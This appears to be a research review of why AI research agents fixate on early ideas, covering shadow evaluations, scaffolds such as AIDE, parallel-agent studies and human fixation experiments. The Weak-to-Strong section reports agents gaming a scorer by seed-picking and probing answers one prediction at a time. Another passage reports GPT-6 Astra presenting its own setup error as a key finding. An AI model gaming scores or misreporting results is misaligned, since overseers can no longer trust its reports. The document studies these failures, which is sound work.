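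Other projects have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers cheaply and announce only the acceptances.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026:

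- **Personas:** Can researchers break a language model's personality into separate traits, and control each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)? The agent also had to test whether the traits affect any behaviour that the training did not target.
- **TabPFN:** Can an alarm detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate? The alarm had to work without knowing the right answers, ignore harmless changes in the data, and exploit something specific to this type of model.

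The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

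In two pilot runs with reasoning turned off, the agents committed to an approach too early. For the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues therefore added a rule that an agent could not start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

The original deadline was 120 hours. As it approached, both agents had rated their drafts below the standard for acceptance and noted what they would do next, so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. Neither agent could have planned for six days from the start.

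David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

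### The Personas run

The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It quickly tested the first, got some basic positive results and disregarded the other two. Its exploration ended after five hours.

The agent set out to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour outside the training. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim within the first ten hours. It then used much more computing time to repeat the negative finding on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

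Africa's review gives a reason to doubt the negative finding. The agent had trained its models on small sets of examples that it had written itself or generated with a model. Africa thought these datasets were the main reason the experiment produced neither reward hacking, in which a model games its score, nor emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Both are hard to produce even in a good experiment, so a weak one could easily fail to produce them. Repeating the experiment on larger models would not help if the training examples were the problem.

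The reviewing subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and asked for stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One compared the agent's method with a rival method that steers a model through its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. When both methods had the same training budget, the result overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent accepted this but continued the project with a more modest claim about measuring traits.

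During the 24-hour extension, the agent committed to a new method and tested it for nine hours on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the result and finished, having used just over a third of its model budget. This was the closest either Opus 4.8 run came to changing its approach late, and it left little time to recover if the method failed.

Africa did find one result interesting. A model could take on the style of a misaligned model without giving seriously misaligned answers, which was unexpected given earlier work on emergent misalignment. But Africa thought the agent's main measure of a trait might be circular. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in their output, so a model could score well just by copying the vocabulary.

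### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent had rejected six approaches by hour 14, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It continued exploring into the second day, then committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. The finding was that an alarm that looks inside the model does no better than methods that use only the model's predictions.

Nguyen called this general conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. But Nguyen also wrote, from experience in the field, that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop its early approaches, though its tests were too small to justify doing so. Its bigger mistake was to generalize from those tests to approaches it had not tried.

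Six failed approaches can be weak evidence that a model contains no usable signal. If the agent initially puts the chance of a signal at 50%, and each approach has a 10% chance of finding one that exists, the chance that a signal exists is still 35% after six failures. If each approach had a 30% chance of finding it, the figure would be 11%. These numbers assume that the attempts are independent, and six similar approaches would provide even less evidence.

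The agent spent most of its remaining time strengthening the negative finding. It showed considerable engineering skill, for example by tracing repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing system directory. When an experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the finding, the agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept its conclusion. That check was sound, but the agent had acted on the early failures without checking them as carefully.

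The agent ran most of its experiments on real datasets with artificial changes, and tested naturally occurring changes only near the end. The alarm it recommended, which used only the model's predictions, scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on natural ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nguyen considered this alarm a copy of existing methods and pointed out that many datasets with natural changes are available. The agent could therefore have run the more realistic test on natural changes much earlier.

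### How weak tests led to a fixed conclusion

Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas and, because they rejected ideas after small tests, worked down to the least ambitious ones. Under the rule on weak tests, failing a test that a good idea could easily fail should have lowered an idea's priority only slightly. Africa noted in a progress report that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

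An agent that abandons ideas too early can later seem justified in sticking with a failing one. Once it has recorded the alternatives as disproved, the remaining claim appears to be the best option, and the agent sees no reason to revisit the others. To change course, it may need to retest an old idea properly instead of thinking of a new one.

A negative claim is especially easy to get stuck on when tests are weak, because each experiment that finds nothing seems to support it. A weak experiment would usually find nothing whether or not the claim was true. In the CRUX runs, insensitive tests could make an unsupported negative conclusion look increasingly secure. METR's NanoGPT test had the opposite problem, where random variation made useless changes look like progress.

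Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had Claude Fable 5 revise the scaffold after the pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single observation and made broad changes that did not address the main failures.

### Why rejections led to caveats instead of a restart

The agents' own reviewing subagents did not accept a single draft in about fifteen rounds of revision across the two runs. They also raised many of the same objections as the human experts:

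| Paper | Human expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The agent hand-picked the traits | The traits were the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure of traits may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failures cannot support a general conclusion | Six failed statistics do not show that there is no advantage |
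| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The recommended method is off-the-shelf and weak |

The agents therefore had the information they needed to question their approach. But these objections arrived alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a reviewer objected that a claim was too broad, an agent could narrow the claim or add a caveat, which took far less work than running a better experiment. These changes made the papers more accurate but didn't make them more useful.

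The reviewers' scores may also have encouraged small revisions by making the drafts seem close to acceptance. The subagents mostly gave a "Weak Reject", while the human experts thought the papers were far below the standard. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite harsher reviews from the other tools.

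The reviewing subagent also saw only the finished paper, so its review could not account for how much money was left or which ideas the agent had barely tested. The NeurIPS form is for judging a paper, unlike the Station prompt described earlier, which has agents judge whether to continue a line of research.

Repeated rejection by the AI reviewers would not have been a reliable signal to restart anyway, and their specific objections were more informative. Neither paper was good, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. If a reviewer rejects every paper, its rejections are no reason to expect a different approach to do better.

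The task may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not instead report that they had failed to answer the question. Near the deadline, a carefully worded negative paper might have been the best they could do. But that does not explain why the TabPFN agent stopped looking for a new approach when it still had most of its time and money.

### Accidental session resets

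A bug in OpenClaw repeatedly crashed the agents' sessions. Kirgis and colleagues patched the scaffold to start a new session after each crash and direct the agent to its project files with a short summary of the error. Sessions restarted this way 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost accumulated context each time.

The TabPFN agent never changed its approach after the first fourteen hours, despite these interruptions. This is only weak evidence against using a context reset to break fixation, because the project files survived and the agent could read its old conclusions in them. An agent that received only the original question might have behaved differently.

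The resets could also have worsened the agents' performance. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite very different numbers of resets. But with only one run per question, they cannot separate the effect of the resets from differences between the projects.

Losing context may also help explain why the agents stopped following instructions. They acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its single paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool it had.

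### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To see whether OpenClaw was responsible for the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with budget left, a second GPT-5.6 Sol model reviewed its draft and the scaffold resumed the agent's run. Similarly, the PostTrainBench team had to manually prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

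GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, about seven times as fast as Opus 4.8 had on the same question. It used most of that time to try different hypotheses and began scaling up a candidate only after most of its token budget was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for only a couple of rounds of work. The draft had misformatted figures and no appendices.

Like Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative finding, but it improved on the earlier run by finding and using a dataset with a naturally occurring change.

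Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the repeat reproduced nearly all of the original failures. The weak experiments and poor budgeting fit that conclusion, but their account does not show GPT-5.6 Sol settling on an approach too early. The model seems to have kept exploring until it had too little of its budget left for a thorough test. Advice to explore longer might have helped Opus 4.8 but made GPT-5.6 Sol's problem worse.

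The model, scaffold and review loop all changed together, so the repeat cannot show which of them caused GPT-5.6 Sol's faster spending.

### Rival explanations and missing comparisons

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to a belief and stops responding properly to new evidence. The remedy might depend on the cause. An agent short of ideas might benefit from a hint, one that misjudges evidence might need larger tests, and one locked into a belief might do better if a new agent took over without its conclusions. The coauthors did not test these remedies separately.

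Africa and Nguyen both found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a shortage of ideas does not easily explain the early decisions. The agents may still have run short of ideas after rejecting those hypotheses, since they responded to later criticism with only small changes.

The lack of a clear measure of success could partly explain this. On TasteVal, where Opus 4.8 could see how each submission scored, it reached the same results as the best human attempts with only slightly more computing time. In the shadow evaluations, it received reviews but no score that would reliably rise when it moved to a better idea, and designing a sound test was part of the task.

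The experiment also did not test human researchers under the same limits. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing time, so their papers do not show what a person could have achieved in six days. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a human researcher might have changed course earlier, but a person facing the same deadline could also have produced a narrow negative result.

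The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves. This could have made them harsher, especially towards approaches that differed from their own. However, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections without having written a competing paper, so bias probably doesn't explain all of the criticism. It could still have affected the exact scores.

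The team's expectations could also have influenced how it read the logs. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Before seeing any results, seven of 12 surveyed collaborators predicted that if the agents fell short, the main cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement. But the collaborators were not always right. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug.

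Two questions are also too few to show how often agents fail in these ways. Kirgis and colleagues think even several more weeks would probably not have led the agents to a positive result. The unspent budgets and the failed extension are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test a longer deadline or start fresh runs. Reasoning helped somewhat, since the pilot runs without it produced worse literature reviews and less readable papers, but those runs failed in the same basic ways.

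### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested later models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported that agents failed all three tasks a researcher gave them. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a set of forecasts. The researcher gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, which fixed some problems but led to new ones. The researcher judged it better to rewrite the article from scratch than to keep correcting the draft.

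By October, Epoch AI had expanded the test to 11 tasks, which included designing research projects, writing short reports and building interactive data tools. Six models each received about as much context as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results.

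*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that the models it was testing gave no answer in 22% of runs. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

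GPT-6 Astra treated a problem with its experiment as evidence about what it was studying, a mistake that resembles those in the shadow evaluations. An agent that does this while choosing between approaches could abandon a good approach because of a bad setting.

The November results included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

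The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that overrates its current draft will underestimate how much it could gain by starting again, so this bias could contribute to both fixation and early stopping. The results do not show whether these models would have done better by pivoting. An agent that relied on its first attempt might never have considered an alternative, or it might have considered one and wrongly judged it worse.

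Some results have improved quickly. If Epoch AI graded both rounds the same way, the leading Claude model's average rose by 17 points in about a month, although the leading OpenAI model's did not rise. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

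The open-ended parts of research remain harder for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, another Epoch AI test. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 in the original study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

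## Varying how widely agents search

A scaffold can make an agent try several approaches even when the model would have kept working on its first. The model still writes the code, but the scaffold selects which version the model works on next. Researchers can therefore change the scaffold, or one part of it, to test whether agents do better when they search more widely.

### Branching by a fixed rule

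The best-known scaffold of this kind is AIDE, which most later machine-learning engineering agents build on, according to *MLE-World* (2026). Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe how it stores every program the model writes as a node in a tree. At each step, a fixed rule picks one of three actions:

1. **Draft:** If the tree has fewer than a set number of initial solutions, the model writes a new one from scratch.
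2. **Debug:** Otherwise, if a program has crashed and has not reached the limit on successive repairs, the model tries to fix it.
3. **Improve:** Otherwise, the model makes one change to the best working program so far, such as switching to a different training algorithm.

AIDE runs the new program, records its score and applies the rule again. When time runs out, it submits the program with the best validation score.

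In a single continuous run, the model has its history in context and chooses whether to repair, refine or start over. AIDE instead gives the model only the program it is to change and a short summary of earlier attempts. AIDE also limits repairs, which stops one broken program from using the whole budget.

However, AIDE's rule can cause premature abandonment. Suppose draft A scores 0.80 and draft B scores 0.78, but B would reach 0.90 with some tuning. AIDE works on A because it scores higher. The best score among A and its revisions can never fall, so AIDE never returns to B. The rule can also cause fixation, because AIDE writes no new drafts after the first few and keeps adjusting its best program even if that program has stopped improving.

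On RE-Bench, human experts took about six hours to catch up with AIDE running on o1-preview. Jiang and colleagues suggest that always improving the best program may trap AIDE in local optima. On one task, the agent tended to repeat small patches instead of finding new strategies.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a variant, AIDE85, that branches throughout the run. Every five steps, it copies the best program and has the model improve the copy using a different strategy. It chooses among strategies with a bandit rule, which favours those that have worked but still tries the others.

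AIDE did well against continuous agents in early tests on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE and 4.4% with OpenHands, a general coding scaffold. But Jiang and colleagues note that the other agents tended to stop early or struggle to refine their work, so AIDE may have scored higher partly because it used more of the 24 hours allowed.

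### Do agents with more varied ideas do better?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied variety directly by analysing 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. They ran six models in two tree-search scaffolds, using 264,000 hours of GPU time. For each run, they noted the type of model the agent planned to train in each of its first drafts (at most five), such as a transformer or a set of decision trees.

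They measured diversity by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of drafts that use type *i*. An agent that always chose the same type would score 0 bits, and one that spread its drafts evenly over eight types would score 3 bits.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.66 for rank against the human competitors and 0.72 for a score scaled between the worst and best human results.

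These correlations do not show that variety caused the better results. The agents fell into two clusters, with o3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scoring high on both diversity and medals, and Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM scoring low on both. More capable models may both know more methods and write better code.

The entropy figures also reflect how much an agent's methods vary between tasks, not just how widely it branches within one. They range from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits, but five drafts can produce at most 2.3 bits, so each figure must combine drafts from many tasks. An agent could therefore raise its entropy by matching its method to the task, even if it tried only one method on each. A second measure avoids this problem by counting the different types among the first five drafts on each task. The stronger group averaged 3.5 types and the weaker group 2.8.

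### Making the ideas more alike

Audran-Reiss and colleagues then varied the diversity of one model's ideas, using DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks with ten runs per task. Their scaffolds normally showed the model its earlier drafts and told it to vary its ideas, start simple, and make later drafts more complex. In the low-diversity version, the prompt asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts and left out the instructions on variety and complexity.

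The change worked as intended. The share of tasks on which the agent drafted no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. Performance fell in both scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Drafts | Runs earning a medal | Runs with a valid submission | Average percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Varied | 45.5% | 98% | 64 |
| Greedy search | Similar | 38.6% | 92% | 60 |
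| Monte Carlo tree search | Varied | 47.0% | 98% | 65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Similar | 38.6% | 90% | 60 |

The model stayed the same, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the drop of 6.9 to 8.4 percentage points in medal rate. But besides having less variety, the low-diversity agents also lost the advice to begin with something simple, which could have led to fewer valid submissions.

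About half of the lost medals came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by protecting agents against ideas they could not implement. If an agent has a 30% chance of being unable to build any given approach, five drafts of one approach would all fail 30% of the time, while five unrelated approaches would all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

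Newer models write and debug code better than DeepSeek R1, so they should have less need for varied ideas as a safeguard against failed implementations. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter more in future for exploring possible solutions, but they could not test this separately while agents still struggled to implement their ideas.

The experiment shows that making ideas more alike than usual does harm, but not that making them more varied than usual would help. In a separate test, the researchers removed the features that encourage variety and changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This had no clear effect on medals.

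The search rule seems to have mattered less than the variety of the drafts. Monte Carlo tree search, which balances revisiting high-scoring branches with trying less-explored ones, beat greedy search by only 1.5 points with the ordinary prompts. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, an earlier study of search rules on MLE-bench, concluded that results depend on how well the rule works with the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving programs. A wider search may not help much if those instructions keep leading the agent to write the same kind of program.

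### Does broad search beat deep search?

*FML-bench* compares agents that search in different ways on machine-learning research problems. The first version, from 2025, argued that agents that explore broadly outperform agents that pursue a few ideas in depth. The February 2026 version (Zou, Lam and colleagues) makes the softer claim that breadth is an important contributor to good results.

That version has eight tasks, including learning from few examples and defending a model against poisoned data. The AI Scientist, a scaffold from another group, tests many ideas in parallel. The researchers compared it with a commercial version of AIDE and with Claude Code, which they told to refine one line of work. Each agent had three attempts of up to 100 steps, and only its best result counted.

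To measure diversity, the researchers converted each version of the code into a list of numbers that represents its structure, then calculated how far the versions lay from their average:

| Agent | Model | Diversity | Steps completed | Tasks with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | GPT-5 | 28.5 | 100% | 1 (tied) |
| The AI Scientist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 100% | 4 |
| AIDE | GPT-5 | 28.6 | 54% | 1 |
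| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4 | 69% | 2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.8 | 7% | 1 (tied) |

Claude Code completed only about seven of its 100 steps, usually because the model ended the run itself. Early stopping could therefore explain both its low diversity and its weak results. It used more tokens than the AI Scientist but ran for only about 1.2 hours on average, compared with 9 to 12 hours.

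The other two agents give a fairer comparison, although failures in AIDE's cloud service cut some of its runs short. The advantage of the broader scaffold depended on the model. The AI Scientist beat AIDE on five of the eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-5, AIDE beat the AI Scientist on five, despite completing barely half of its steps.

Zou and colleagues also found that diversity correlated positively with performance on five tasks, with a correlation of 0.84 for continual learning. However, the correlation was slightly negative on two other tasks, and they counted p-values up to 0.15 as suggestive evidence, which is a loose standard.

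A larger version, *FML-bench* (2026), appeared in May with 18 tasks and six agents. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, matched a tree-search agent overall, and both did much better than the other four. Autoresearch keeps a change only if it improves the score, and always continues from its current best version. The original claim that broad search beats narrow search therefore does not hold in general. But a narrow search rule can still produce varied ideas, because the model can propose a completely different method as its next change.

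*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) had similarly mixed results. It gave agents 20 tasks from published machine-learning papers, with no starting code. Each agent attempted every task at least ten times, and each run had 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent obtained on the task, and 1 matches the best published result. Failed runs also score 0.

They ran two models both in a greedy tree search and in ReAct, which keeps the model in one continuous line of work:

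| Model | Scaffold | Average score | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tree search | 0.309 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 0.178 | 79.5% |
| CWM | Tree search | 0.287 | 73.5% |
| CWM | ReAct | 0.302 | 91.0% |

Tree search raised GPT-4o's average score a lot and slightly lowered that of CWM, an open model from Meta. CWM's drop seems to come from failed submissions, which were more common under tree search than under ReAct. The valid submissions were better under tree search for both models. Dividing each average by the share of valid submissions gives roughly 0.39 under tree search and 0.33 under ReAct for CWM, and about 0.40 and 0.22 for GPT-4o.

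The advantage also shrank as tasks got harder. On the five easiest tasks, tree-search agents averaged 0.67 and ReAct agents 0.41. Both averaged 0.21 on the second-hardest group, and neither exceeded 0.04 on the hardest. This comparison is rough because the tree-search averages cover six models and the ReAct averages only two. The scaffolds also differed in their tools and prompts, so branching may not explain all of the differences between them.

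### Giving parallel agents different starting directions

Running several agents at once widens a search only if they pursue different ideas. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The agents worked in separate environments but could share findings and code.

Their problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered, measures how far a method moves the strong model from the weak model's accuracy towards the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

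Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This shows that the agents could make very large gains on a problem with a clear score, but the comparison with people is uneven because the agents could invent new methods and had many more hours.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method still worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets, so overfitting to the original test does not fully explain its success. Another of the agents' top methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production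 training system.

In a later study of ways to fix alignment failures such as deception, Anthropic found that its automated researchers' best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team a different, loosely defined starting direction and let the agents in another team choose their own. They had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families, then used entropy to measure how varied the ideas were across agents over time. The agents without assigned directions quickly converged on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. GPT-5 similarly produced variations on one theme in ResearchGym. The team with assigned directions kept its ideas more varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

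This is better evidence for breadth than a comparison between different scaffolds, since both teams used the same model and tools. But each condition had only one team, and the agents shared findings, so their results don't count as nine independent tests. The assigned directions may also have helped by supplying good ideas, as well as by making the agents more varied. Giving every agent on a team the same good direction would have helped separate these explanations.

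Progress was much worse when the researchers gave agents more detailed guidance by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded reasonable did not work. An agent given only a loose direction could change its plan after early bad results.

### What a branching rule cannot do

A scaffold that forces an agent to branch can improve its results without improving the model's judgement about when to switch. If AIDE moves on from a broken program after a fixed number of repairs, the result is not evidence that the model would have known to stop. The same model could still fixate in a scaffold that lets it decide when to switch.

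The rule also works only if the score ranks programs correctly. The shadow evaluations had no such score, and a tree search that ranked approaches by Opus 4.8's small tests would probably have dropped the same ones. Even with a sound score, a rule based only on results can't separate bad ideas from good ones with bugs.

Evolutionary search keeps and modifies the highest-scoring ideas. Wen and colleagues note that it may abandon a whole direction if a training run fails because of a poor setting, while an agent that reads the training log could correct the setting and try again. In early development runs, they also found that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of research steps than with no prescribed workflow. Agents free to choose their own steps could run a small test of an idea before committing to full training. These observations were informal, but they suggest that assigning agents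 different starting points may be better than controlling each later step.

Writing more drafts also leaves an agent less time to improve them. In one run described by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, o3 took two hours to train a toxic-comment detector. At that rate, a 24-hour budget allows twelve training runs. Five drafts would leave seven runs for fixes and improvements, and ten would leave only two. Spreading time more evenly can also lower the chance of success, as in the earlier example with the weak test.

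The MLE-bench data also contain evidence for depth. Models that spent more time on each working solution won more medals on average, which Audran-Reiss and colleagues attribute to those models' ability to build more complex solutions. Like the link between diversity and medals, this is a correlation across models of different ability, so it cannot show how an agent should divide a fixed budget between drafting new solutions and improving old ones.

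## Experiments on people: Einstellung, design fixation and escalation of commitment

A branching rule can make an agent switch, but it does not explain why the agent would otherwise have stayed with its first approach. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people since the 1940s. In their experiments, people reuse a method they have just practised, copy the features of an example, and put more money into a choice that has gone badly. These effects seem to have different causes, so each suggests a different reason why an agent might persist and a different way to help it.

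### A practised method that hides a better one

Abraham Luchins described the first effect in 1942 and called it Einstellung, a German word for a mental set. Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, one fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice. After several problems that needed this method, B − A − 2C, people met others that had a simpler solution:

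| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Practised method (B − A − 2C) | Simpler method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | Does not work |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42, so it fails | 25 |

People kept using the practised method on problems like the second (Binz and Schulz, 2022, *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*). Problems like the third are easy for someone who has not practised, but people who had practised often failed to solve them. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, explain that the resemblance to earlier problems brought the usual method to mind and kept people from seeing alternatives. Luchins had noticed no effect of extra practice, but when Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar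 Task*, people who practised more did worse.

The effect also occurs in experts working on problems in their own field. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate: the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that all good players know, and a less familiar solution that took three moves. The players quickly saw the smothered mate and then could not find the shorter solution. They found it when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, according to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*.

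The researchers also tracked the players' eye movements. Players who believed they were looking for alternatives kept looking at the squares relevant to their first idea, so their own reports were a poor guide to how widely they had searched.

In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), the same researchers found that the Einstellung effect was weaker in stronger players. It still reduced the performance of ordinary experts to about the level of players three standard deviations below them in skill.

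A later chess experiment by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold shows when the effect stops. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes how they tested 17 experts and 17 novices on two kinds of position. In one, the familiar sequence was good but second best, and players rarely looked at the squares that would have led them to the better one. In the other, the familiar sequence was an obvious blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative.

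This differs from the third water-jar problem, where people stayed stuck even though their method gave the wrong answer. The chess experts may have recovered more easily because they knew many other manoeuvres. Luchins's participants had practised only one method, so they may have had nothing to replace it with even if they saw that it had failed.

### Copying an example, flaws included

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students design problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution, and they reproduced many of its features. Jansson and Smith called this effect design fixation.

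For the bicycle rack, the researchers counted how many designs sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had railings for the tyres. In one experiment, 15 students worked without an example and 16 with one, according to the notes on the paper in Edrawsoft's *Design fixation*. Students who saw an example copied its flaws as well as its useful features. The brief for the coffee cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both. Students who saw it often included them too.

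Design fixation differs slightly from an agent's fixation on a failing approach, because a designer can copy an example before seeing any evidence against it. Design fixation could still explain how an agent comes to choose a poor approach. For instance, ResearchGym's starting code for continual learning included LoRA, and every run the researchers checked on that problem used LoRA.

A design can share a feature with an example without the designer having copied it. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of 16 senior mechanical engineering students, examines whether such similarities come from unconscious conformity or from sampling probability. Under the second explanation, some ideas come to mind so readily that many designers would produce them without seeing an example. Jansson and Smith's comparison group helps to rule this out, but most studies of AI agents have no such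 group. To show that starting code causes fixation, researchers would have to give some agents the same task without it.

### Putting more money into one's own failed choice

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment with roughly 240 business students introduced the idea of escalation of commitment. In the scenario, a company with falling income gives extra development money to either its consumer products or its industrial products. Participants then see five years of results and divide another $20 million between the two however they like.

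In Staw's experiment, some participants chose a product themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it. The product then did either well or badly. Participants gave a failing product far more money if they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people keep investing to prove that their first decision was right.

The effect has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish-speaking participants and found no sign of it. People gave somewhat more money to a product that was doing well, and who had chosen the product made no difference. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

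Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it and because writing can improve memory. If writing down their reasons is what commits people to a choice, dropping the step could have removed the effect.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's findings have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) used the condition in which Staw's participants had escalated most, but their own participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money about equally. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's findings. In one experiment, German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not.

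### The sunk-cost effect

Experiments on escalation and on the sunk-cost effect vary different things, although people often treat the two effects as the same. Staw's scenario varies only personal responsibility, because the company has spent the same amount whoever made the choice. Sunk-cost experiments change how much someone has already spent.

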